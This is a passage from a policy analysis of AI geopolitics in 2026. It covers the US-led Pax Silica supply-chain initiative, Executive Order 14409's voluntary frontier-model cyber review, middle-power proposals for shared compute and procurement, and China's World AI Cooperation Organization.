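NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version, in which the signatories recall Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, object to "coercive dependencies" and promise to build only networks free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". The text that Australia published contains none of these phrases. The most likely explanation is that NE Global had an earlier draft and that some partners wanted a supply-chain agreement without praise for Trump or such obvious references to China.

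Pax Silica's first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February, and the Philippines, Finland, Sweden and Norway were members by June. At a second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, Helberg announced that the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would follow that week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported 22 members, while The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reported 24. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, put the total at 25 by August.

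The members have much of what the supply chain needs, including Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory, and Gulf money and energy. But signing an agreement will not reduce China's dominance of mineral refining until someone builds refineries elsewhere. Canada, which has both minerals and AI researchers, attended the first summit as a guest and had not joined by the second.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America describes Pax Silica as "hub-and-spoke", meaning that the United States supplements the general declaration with separate agreements based on what each partner has to offer. For instance, the United States plans an economic security zone with Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies. An industrial park is planned in the Philippines for refining minerals, packaging chips and other manufacturing. This approach is quicker than negotiating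 one treaty with two dozen governments. It also suits Washington, because each partner deals mainly with the United States and has little opportunity to combine with the others.

### The Pax Fund and the Panama pilot

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. Helberg hopes this will attract much larger private investment. In CFR's *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, he described the fund as a way to "leverage public dollars" and traced his office's use of economics for strategic ends to the Marshall Plan. Bean names SoftBank of Japan and two state-owned investors, Singapore's Temasek and the Emirates' Mubadala, as proposed sources of capital.

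The fund is still mostly a plan. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent by mid-November. Even the full $250 million would be small compared with the Chinese government's spending on AI and chips.

The shipping project in Panama is further along. The State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), a notice posted on 1 July, invited companies to build a "Silicon Highway" with money from the fund. It offered up to three awards of $1 million to $50 million each, and applications closed on 20 August. Helberg calls the resulting service Pax Pass.

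A shipper of AI chips, for example, would register its cargo on a platform that attaches a cryptographic record of its origin. Software would compare that record with customs declarations, manifests and shipping data to estimate the risk. Approved shipments would be processed faster, and inspectors could spend their time on suspicious ones. National customs authorities would still make the legal decisions. Bean points out that real-time tracking could also help officials enforce export controls on chips, which would matter because many smuggled chips reach China. A second phase would extend the system to India, some Latin American countries and even Indonesia, which had not joined Pax Silica when he wrote.

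Faster passage through Panama is a modest benefit, but at least members could get it and outsiders would not. Bureaucracy Times found no evidence by 17 November that the department had chosen a company or that the system was running. It also raises questions about who would see the commercial data and how a firm could challenge a mistaken risk score.

Bean supports the initiative but is fairly impatient with it. He lists the criticisms that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, then argues that it is still the best available way to keep American technological leadership. He warns that if partners see no clear benefits, it will fail to keep authoritarian countries from dominating these technologies. He wanted investments, contracts to buy minerals, construction work or a line in the federal budget by the first anniversary in December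 2026.

Before then, the administration produced another declaration, which ten governments signed in San Francisco on 15 November. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on two kinds of asset to protect: sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could give a hostile state military, intelligence or economic advantages, and infrastructure such as ports, power networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

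This is more specific than the 2025 text, and working groups could eventually produce common lists of technologies to control. But the ten include neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, so the group lacks the two places with the most control over chipmaking. Pax Silica's clearest success has been adding members, but joining requires almost nothing of a government, so the number of members is weak evidence that they would make sacrifices for one another.

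### The AI Opportunity statement

Thirty-five countries and regions signed the joint statement at the June summit, including some that had not joined Pax Silica itself. Helberg said it reflected the idea that governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity", not primarily that of restriction. The text, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, has three priorities:

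- **Regulation that favours innovation.** Governments support policies that promote investment and let companies and citizens "test, deploy, and scale" AI.
- **Cooperation on supply.** They plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries.
- **Private industry.** They want venture capital to move easily across borders, more data centres, wider access to compute, and both open and closed models.

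The phrase "our AI stack" includes the smaller signatories, although most of them make few of the stack's parts. It gives them a possible role as suppliers or resellers, but the signatories have not agreed on who would supply what or how to divide the revenue. The statement includes no common tests for dangerous models, no duty to report accidents and no mention of biological weapons or loss of control. It refers to "secure and trusted" AI, but mostly in connection with supply and investment.

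The statement is most useful to Washington in arguments about regulation. When a signatory's parliament considers a strict AI law, an American diplomat can remind the government that it has endorsed a "pro-growth regulatory environment." Washington could not easily stop the law this way, because the government has promised nothing definite.

Helberg has gone further in his own writing, calling digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urging countries to depend on strong partnerships with the United States instead, according to the Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica*. The economic argument for this is reasonable, since few countries could make competitive chips or frontier models alone and most would waste money trying. But a government may accept that argument and still worry about what happens if the partnership goes wrong. It could prepare by, for example, running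 an existing open-weight model on its own servers, which costs far less than training a new one.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration sees some danger in frontier models, mainly to computer systems. At the June summit Helberg said he viewed danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security". Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, takes much the same approach.

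The order directs several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), to build classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Because the tests and the threshold are secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing developers equally.

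Developers can then take part in a voluntary scheme. First, they discuss with officials whether a model under development is likely to count as covered. Second, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains, they give the government access for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. Third, the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These could include operators of power grids or other critical infrastructure, who would get time to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers had the same model.

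The 30 days come before even the release to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, so a model could reach ordinary customers well over a month after officials first see it. Trump's disclaimer covers preclearance and permits as well as licences, so the government can ask a developer to wait but cannot use this order to require it to.

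A much tougher earlier draft of the executive order included a mandatory 90-day review and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he thought the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The final version shows that his administration tends to favor speed over caution when it has to choose in advance.

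In Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, lawyers warn that participation in the scheme may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Companies that want federal contracts have a further reason to agree. The administration can also use other powers when persuasion fails, including the export controls it applied to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

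### Where the two American-led positions part

Both camps want to keep American developers ahead, provide more energy for data centres, and secure the supply of chips. They disagree most about whether partners must share political values. Pax Silica includes Qatar and the Emirates, which are monarchies without competitive national elections. Helberg presents this as a strength. He told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had signed the same document and so agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies".

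The practical case for admitting non-democracies is good, because a coalition of democracies alone would have to do without some minerals, energy and investment. But the administration also drops Amodei's condition that members not use AI for repression, so a Pax Silica member could use American chips to track its dissidents without breaking any promise in the declaration.

They also disagree on common safety rules. Amodei wants coalition members to coordinate these rules and a domestic regulator to enforce them. Executive Order 14409 covers cyber capabilities and is not binding, and the AI Opportunity statement encourages its signatories to regulate less. The administration believes the United States can deal with serious threats through its own security agencies, without giving foreign governments a say over American companies. That may work for a dangerous American model, but it would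 do little about one released by a foreign developer. Allies also cannot adopt the NSA's tests as a shared standard because the tests are classified.

Lastly, the administration and Amodei differ over exports. The administration comes close to defining winning as gaining a larger share of the world market. Under the export programme, a sale is already a success if the customer buys American AI instead of Chinese. Amodei sees access to American AI mainly as a way to persuade other governments to adopt the coalition's standards.

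### Selling the stack and holding back the best models

An export policy on this scale conflicts with the wish to control the most capable models. Reporters asked the State Department about this conflict in June, after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic had cut off all foreign nationals, including citizens of Pax Silica countries. A representative told The National that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive". Helberg said the careful approach to releases was meant to protect "friends and partners around the world" from attack.

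For most customers the two aims are compatible. A tax office or hospital rarely needs a model that came out this week, so Washington could sell chips and slightly older models widely and hold back only the newest for a while. Whether that works depends on how the delay compares with the American lead. If American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and foreign customers wait two months for each new release, they can still buy a model about six months ahead of the Chinese alternative. If they had to wait ten months, the Chinese model would be better, and probably cheaper as well.

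The executive order's 30 days are short by this measure, even with some extra time for trusted partners. An open-ended ban is a bigger problem for customers, because they cannot plan around a delay of unknown length. The declaration doesn't help much. It covers frontier models, but its signatories only "endeavor" to provide access, and joining Pax Silica does not make a country's companies trusted partners under the order.

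How much control Washington keeps also depends on what it sells. It can cut off a closed model at any time, which makes the export safer for the United States and riskier for the buyer. Chips are harder to take back once they are in a foreign data centre. The Emirates have proposed, as a compromise, a platform that would provide verifiable information on the location, control and authorised use of advanced American chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. That could reassure Washington about smuggling, but only if buyers are willing to let it see what happens inside their data centres. American open-weight models would give foreign buyers the most security because nobody can withdraw them, but that also makes them the hardest to reconcile with controls on dangerous capabilities.

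## The case for middle powers acting together

In *Davos 2026*, a January speech to the World Economic Forum, Mark Carney (2026) argued that middle powers should act together because great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce countries that depend on them. In his account, a smaller country that negotiates alone with a hegemon takes whatever the hegemon offers, and competes with its neighbours "to be the most accommodating". If countries tried to make everything at home instead, he argued, the world would be poorer and more fragile. Carney treats sovereignty as a kind of insurance, which countries can buy more cheaply together than alone.

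He mentioned AI only briefly. He said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run enormous cloud data centres. He calls his general approach "variable geometry", which means joining different coalitions for different problems. In the same speech he reaffirmed Canada's commitment to NATO, described G7 buyers' clubs for minerals and announced a strategic partnership with China. This approach helps to explain his answer at Évian five months later, because it allows Canada to accept American leadership on common standards and still pay for computing power that Washington doesn't control.

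No middle power has the money or chips to keep up with the United States or China in AI on its own. A country that relies on American or Chinese models can also lose access to them, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026. Advocates of cooperation therefore argue that middle powers should pool their resources, which would give them a choice of supplier and some bargaining power. Whether pooling would bring these benefits is doubtful and depends on what the resources are used for. Some advocates want to build a frontier model. Others care more about who controls the AI in hospitals and power grids, or think middle powers can gain influence by mediating between Washington and Beijing.

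### Building a frontier model together

The most ambitious plan is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by 29 researchers including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It proposes a research partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The researchers think that if these countries adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier can take their data, raise prices or withhold its best models, but that if they hold back, their economies and armed forces will fall behind.

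The plan rests on five arguments:

1. **Compute.** Training a model costs the same whether one country or ten will use it, so a group can split a bill that is too large for each member. Running the model costs more as more people use it, but each country can pay for its own users.
2. **Talent.** Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some might return for a good salary and a project they believed in.
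3. **Data.** Most training data is already public. The expensive part is cleaning it and paying experts to label it, and members could share that cost and add data from their own industries.
4. **Research bets.** The partnership would put its money into approaches that don't require American scale, such as new algorithms for reasoning.
5. **Reliability.** Companies in high-value industries want AI they can control and trust before they use it widely. Countries with strong data protection and dependable courts may be well placed to sell it to them.

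The compute argument is the strongest, because sharing a fixed cost reduces what each member pays. The talent figure measures ties abroad and is weak evidence of who would move, since a researcher who grew up in France and has spent twenty years in California counts towards the 87. The evidence for research bets is that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France spent less than the leaders, but the paper describes their results as "below but comparable to" frontier models, which is a reason to expect a good model near the frontier. American developers also have a reason to be reliable, because they want the same customers.

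Abecassis and colleagues argue against relying on open-weight models, even though they cost almost nothing to obtain. Some licences restrict military or commercial use, they note, and governments will probably stop developers from releasing weights once the models become dangerous enough, which would widen the gap between open and closed models. They also expect less capable models to make followers' whole economies less efficient while the leaders reinvest their profits. The worry about future releases is reasonable, but a government can keep a model it has already downloaded, so it would lose access only to later improvements.

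The partnership would have a few core research sites, since top researchers work best when enough of them are together. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access in proportion to what they gave, as at CERN. Appointed managers would make most decisions without waiting for every government to agree. The paper also cites Airbus, which several European countries built to compete with American aircraft makers.

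Neither precedent fits very well. Belfield objects to the CERN comparison because particle physics has little military use, and that objection applies here too. Airbus is closer, since it had to win customers from an established American rival. But an airliner can sell for decades, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months, so the partnership would have to keep paying for new ones. Abecassis and colleagues accept that their precedents would need significant changes to work at this speed.

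A more basic problem is that access to computing power "in practice" means American-made chips, according to the paper's notes. A project meant to free its members from dependence on the United States would therefore need US permission to buy its most important equipment. The authors propose reducing this dependence over time by investing in chipmaking, which is slow and expensive. They also argue that a failed attempt would still leave members with researchers, datasets and data centres. That is probably true, though they concede that only a model competitive with the frontier would reduce the vulnerability they describe.

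### Keeping control of critical uses

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets a more modest goal, since it assumes that a coalition cannot match the United States or China across the whole supply chain and shouldn't try. Middle powers would share only what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing clusters and testing. Each would control its own applications and make sure it could move its data and software between suppliers. Brookings calls this "modular sovereignty". Members would use an American or Chinese open-weight model if it was good enough and could be made secure.

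The proposal concentrates on industrial AI, in places such as factories, ports, railways, power grids and hospitals. American platforms are less entrenched there than in offices, but Chinese companies are already strong. China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. Brookings wants middle powers to compete where buyers care who operates a system and under which country's laws, and doesn't expect them to beat Chinese companies on price. A regulator, for example, may refuse to let a Chinese company control part of the electricity grid however cheap its product is.

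Japan, South Korea and Europe would form the core. Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and other machines. Japanese manufacturers also have decades of factory-floor data, which they could use to train a shared model without the raw data leaving each plant. South Korea makes most of the world's computer memory. By its science ministry's count, it produced eight notable AI models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. Europe would bring large industrial customers and a continental market.

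Public purchasing is the main tool. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. Under the proposal, governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories for several years and let suppliers from the other member countries compete for it. Companies with firm orders can borrow against them, and early customers generate the data needed to improve the product. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had its own balance sheet and binding orders from airlines, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for. Gaia-X never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

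World trade rules and the EU's own procurement law limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers. Brookings wants governments to make full use of the security exceptions. The coalition it proposes would have stricter membership rules than Pax Silica. Members would get access in return for contributions, major spending would need a supermajority, and any member that stopped contributing would lose access to the shared computing power. Members could still work with American and Chinese companies.

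This plan is more convincing than a joint frontier model, because a hospital system can be valuable without using the world's best AI. The argument about bargaining power is weaker. Brookings lists European lithography machines and Korean memory among the things American companies need, but warns that using them to apply pressure would invite a confrontation. If their owners promise not to use this leverage, it may make Washington more careful, but it wouldn't help much once a dispute had begun.

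The plan also depends on American chips. Noetra expects to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, which remain subject to American law. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, supporting Japanese and Korean factories, and using smaller models that need less compute. These steps would at least delay the effects of a cutoff, since chips already installed in Japan should keep working if Washington blocks new sales.

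### Brokering between the great powers

A middle power might also gain influence without building much AI. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, studies "technological swing states", which have technical ability and room for manoeuvre but cannot impose rules on others. Because nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, regulators rely on audits, certificates and reporting rules instead of inspecting the model's reasoning. The United States and China cannot easily verify each other's claims about AI, so Tran thinks a trusted third country could gain influence by running such checks and translating between the two countries' rules.

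South Korea, one of Tran's three cases, delays and hedges. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but it is an American ally and depends on American equipment. When Washington restricted chipmaking tools in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. This gave the companies time to adjust before choosing where to invest.

Singapore works with different partners on different tasks. It has many submarine cables and data centres. In 2019 it published a model framework for governing AI that companies and industry groups have used as a template. India tries to change what the negotiation is about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it shifted the discussion from security and precaution towards development and inclusion, and Tran finds similar language in later AI negotiations.

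All three strategies take few resources, and the Korean waivers were commercially valuable. But this influence can be fragile. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke the waivers, and Korea lost its place in the top tier of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule when the administration scrapped the rule. None of the cases shows Washington and Beijing relying on a third country to check each other's models, which would be the clearest evidence for the theory. Tran doesn't claim that the three governments planned these strategies or that a central position automatically gives a country leverage.

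Brokering is also hard to reconcile with Carney's doctrine. Korea negotiated its waivers alone, which is the kind of bilateral bargaining he warns against. All three of Tran's swing states have since signed the Pax Silica declaration. The declaration is loose enough for them to keep hedging, but their signatures suggest that a broker's independence is limited when one side controls the chips.

### What governments have done so far

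Canada has gone furthest in turning Carney's doctrine into policy. Bloomberg Government's *Canada to Provide Funding, Buy Equity Stakes in AI Startups* (2026) describes a June plan to create "national champions" and raise the share of Canadian businesses using AI from 12% in 2025 to 60% by 2034. The government's earlier bill to regulate AI comprehensively died in January 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, the government now prefers to build its own capacity, legislate against specific harms and form coalitions issue by issue.

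The largest single investment came on 29 October, when Carney committed up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere. Under the conditions that the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) set out in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there and spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional Canadian computing infrastructure by 2030. The government will pay in stages and check progress. Private investors include Nvidia, so even this sovereignty project has an American chip company among its owners. *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that the funding round could reach $7 billion.

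Ottawa is also paying for computing power. The November budget proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). At about 1,000 watts per AI chip, that could power at most half a million chips, and fewer once cooling is included. One aim is to help smaller start-ups that larger buyers are crowding out (Nichols, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, 2026). A separate C$1 billion fund will cover up to 80% of companies' eligible computing costs from providers that Canadians own and control (McIntyre, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, 2026). Foreign-owned providers do not qualify, even if their data centres are in Canada.

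Germany is Canada's closest partner in this. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, presented the two countries' alliance at a conference in September (Hogg, 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). In April the Canadian developer Cohere announced a merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*), and the German retail group Schwarz is investing in Cohere alongside the Canadian government. Merging two small developers is much simpler than founding a new CERN, but it leaves a company in control of the result.

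The day after the Cohere announcement, Carney met EU leaders in Montréal. In Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026), they launched an Alliance for the Future, intended to create a "common prosperity and economic security space". The alliance is based on reciprocity in industries where both sides want closer cooperation, and this could eventually support the shared purchasing Brookings recommends. They also promised closer digital ties. Canada is negotiating a form of associate EU membership, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney pursuing 'associate' EU membership* (2026).

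The EU's main AI infrastructure programme will build gigafactories, large computing centres for training and running models. Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027, with over 100,000 specialised chips each. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven, but Brookings doesn't expect the first to operate until about mid-2028. Brookings attributes Europe's slow progress largely to national rivalry, as governments argue over who will host the computers, whose company will lead and who will pay.

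Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Other governments took an interest in April 2026 when the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the minister responsible, promised to publish advice on testing. But she said that work with other middle powers should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, as quoted in ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

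Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. The testers at Britain's AI Security Institute would be useful to countries that cannot afford their own. However, the institute examines models under agreements with American companies, so it has a reason not to quarrel with them. Britain may also be better suited to brokering international agreements than to leading a separate group. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) suggests using the British presidency of the G20 to seek safeguards against losing control of AI, which it says would need both the United States and China.

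### What the money would buy

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, by Brookings' figures, much of it on AI infrastructure. The table shows how long the five companies would take to spend the amounts announced by Canada and the EU at that rate. The exchange rates are from Brookings and Chang (2026), *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence*.

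| Commitment | Amount | In US dollars | Equivalent spending time for the five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's stake in Cohere | up to C$1.6 billion | $1.1 billion | 14 hours |
| Canada's 2024 commitment to compute | C$2 billion | $1.4 billion | 18 hours |
| EU gigafactories, public money | up to €10 billion | $11.7 billion | 6 days |
| EU gigafactories, with hoped-for private money | €30 billion | $35 billion | 18 days |

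The comparison makes the governments' spending look larger than it is, because their money will be spread over several years. Meta alone plans to spend C$13 billion on one data centre in Alberta, more than six times Canada's 2024 commitment.

The gap in chips is similar. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI data that Abecassis and colleagues cite. The United States had 1,079,000, almost fourteen times as much. Five gigafactories with 100,000 newer chips each would greatly increase Europe's computing power, but American companies will also have added more by 2028.

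Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for the leading training cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. If Europe put all $35 billion into one site, it could just about afford a leading cluster in 2028, with some money left for buildings and power. Divided among seven sites, the money comes to about $5 billion each, less than the projected cost of the leading cluster in 2026. Linking several sites for one training run would help, though according to the paper, concentrated chips would still perform somewhat better.

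Even the single cluster would be out of date a year or two later, and the partnership would have to pay for a larger one. The projections may also be too low, since they put the leading training run at $1.1 billion in 2026, while the paper notes that Amodei had predicted $5 billion to $10 billion. So current plans could support a good model somewhat behind the frontier, but not a programme that stays there.

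Europe's ability to match American spending on AI is limited more by politics than by economics. Matching the five American firms would cost about €600 billion a year, or roughly 4% of the EU's GDP on Brookings' figures. Countries have spent that share of GDP on defence when they felt threatened, but no European government has proposed spending anything close to it on AI.

Brookings' plan is more affordable but still expensive. Brookings estimates that a serious effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and acknowledges that existing European and national programmes offer only tens of billions. Government purchasing could narrow the gap. In the EU, 1% of public procurement is €20 billion a year, twice the public money in the gigafactory tender, or €100 billion over five years, before counting Japan and South Korea. Even 1% would be ambitious, because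 much of what governments buy has little to do with AI. But governments could start with a few hospitals or power grids and still get something useful, whereas half a training cluster would be little help in reaching the frontier.

Brokering costs least because it mainly needs diplomats, testers and a good reputation, but it provides no computing power if a supplier cuts a country off. The most realistic combination is probably shared purchasing for critical systems, open-weight models as a backup, and joint testing led by countries such as Britain. A joint frontier model would need money that these governments have so far shown no sign of committing.

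### Helberg's objection

The economics partly support Helberg's charge that digital sovereignty is counterproductive. Canada's own compute will be smaller in scale and probably more expensive than what it could rent from American companies, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and money spent on it can't go toward helping businesses use AI. A country could spend heavily on independence and end up with worse technology that few people want.

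Brookings answers much of this without naming Helberg. It agrees that self-sufficiency is out of reach and wants middle powers to keep working with American suppliers. But it argues that they also need alternatives in a few important areas, so that one government's decision cannot stop essential services. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise describes sovereign AI as the ability to influence, develop and deploy the technology in line with national interests, which doesn't require making all of it at home.

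Helberg's argument is therefore much stronger against attempts to copy the whole American industry than against a reserve system for a hospital or power grid. Carney's comparison with insurance fits such a system, which would look like a waste of money in every year without a cut-off. Whether it is worth buying depends on how much it costs and how likely a cut-off is, and the events of June 2026 made a cut-off seem more likely.

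Washington could also make the choice harder. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was evidently China's WAICO, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If its position became policy, members of Pax Silica might have to choose between American partnership and the variable geometry that Carney recommends.

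## China's alternative organisation and its claim to lead

The draft US letter suggests that Washington sees WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica. Chinese leaders describe the organisation differently, arguing that AI should be open to every state, that closed clubs of rich countries preserve a monopoly, and that developing countries need computing power and trained people before anyone asks them to accept restrictions.

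### The argument in Beijing's terms

China set out this position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Its principles, as China-US Focus quotes them, include a "people-centered approach" and "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit". The Initiative also called for equal rights to develop AI and for an international governance institution under the United Nations, according to Caixin Global's *Humanity’s Fate Can’t Be Entrusted to Algorithms* (2025).

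President Xi Jinping restated the case in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), a speech in Shanghai on 17 July. He asked countries to encourage open-source development and to keep AI under human control. He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security over that of others. He said that AI should not erode the cultures of the countries that use it, and that international cooperation should help the Global South build capacity, to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI".

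Xi named no country, though the remark about national security fits American export controls. In November 2026 Qing Yuan made the complaint more bluntly in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), accuses unnamed countries of issuing repeated export controls and bypassing the UN to form small clubs. Qing argues that these clubs impose a single set of values and shut out the Global South. According to World Bank figures that Qing cites, a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital.

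AI development is concentrated, but China is on the privileged side of the divide, with more computing power than any country except the United States. Johanna Costigan, an editor at Stanford's DigiChina project, writes in the project's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that Beijing's claim to belong to the developing world is "increasingly strained".

China has better evidence that governments want what it is offering. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue in July. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World, quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, telling a panel in Shanghai that "governance is not about regulating at the very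 beginning". That is reasonable advice on licensing frontier developers, since most countries have none, but less reasonable for deepfakes or cyberattacks, which can reach a country with no AI industry. Qing makes a similar point, describing AI-driven attacks on several cities' water and power systems in 2026 that investigators traced to more than one country.

### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. He warned delegates of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi promoted the idea to Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn.

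Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. In 2023, by contrast, China wanted an institution under the UN.

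The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The African and Asian founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan, which has also joined Pax Silica. No Western government signed. India sent officials to the conference but stayed out of WAICO, the only founding member of the BRICS group of emerging economies to do so. With the signatures of Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 30 and 31 July, recorded in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), the number of signatories reached 37.

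RCC's notice *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, helping AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. Six of the founders belong to RCC, a regional communications body. An unsigned explainer in India's World adds that WAICO has a Council and a Secretariat and will coordinate with UN processes. None of these accounts gives a budget or mentions a power to inspect developers or to bind or punish members. China will probably pay for much of the early work, since Xi announced the first programmes himself.

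### What China has promised

The day after the signing, China's economic planning agency and other departments published an action plan in eight areas. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists them:

- high-quality data
- access to computing power
- open-source sharing
- wider use of AI across industries
- training
- rules and standards
- safety governance
- AI for the common good

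The plan doesn't name WAICO, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list".

Xi himself promised that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. He also promised to set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

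A weather warning system could save lives, and a government can check whether it has arrived. The training programme is small by comparison, with 1,000 places a year, or ten per country if 100 countries take part. Qing says that what developing countries most lack for building their own models is computing infrastructure and data in local languages. Xi announced neither. The action plan covers data and computing power, but Xinhua's summary of it gives no quantities or deadlines.

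### Open-weight models as diplomacy

The models that Chinese companies give away are more useful to most countries than anything WAICO has announced. Tanner and colleagues summarise a Brookings discussion in which participants suggested that Chinese capacity-building has come more through these releases than through diplomatic commitments.

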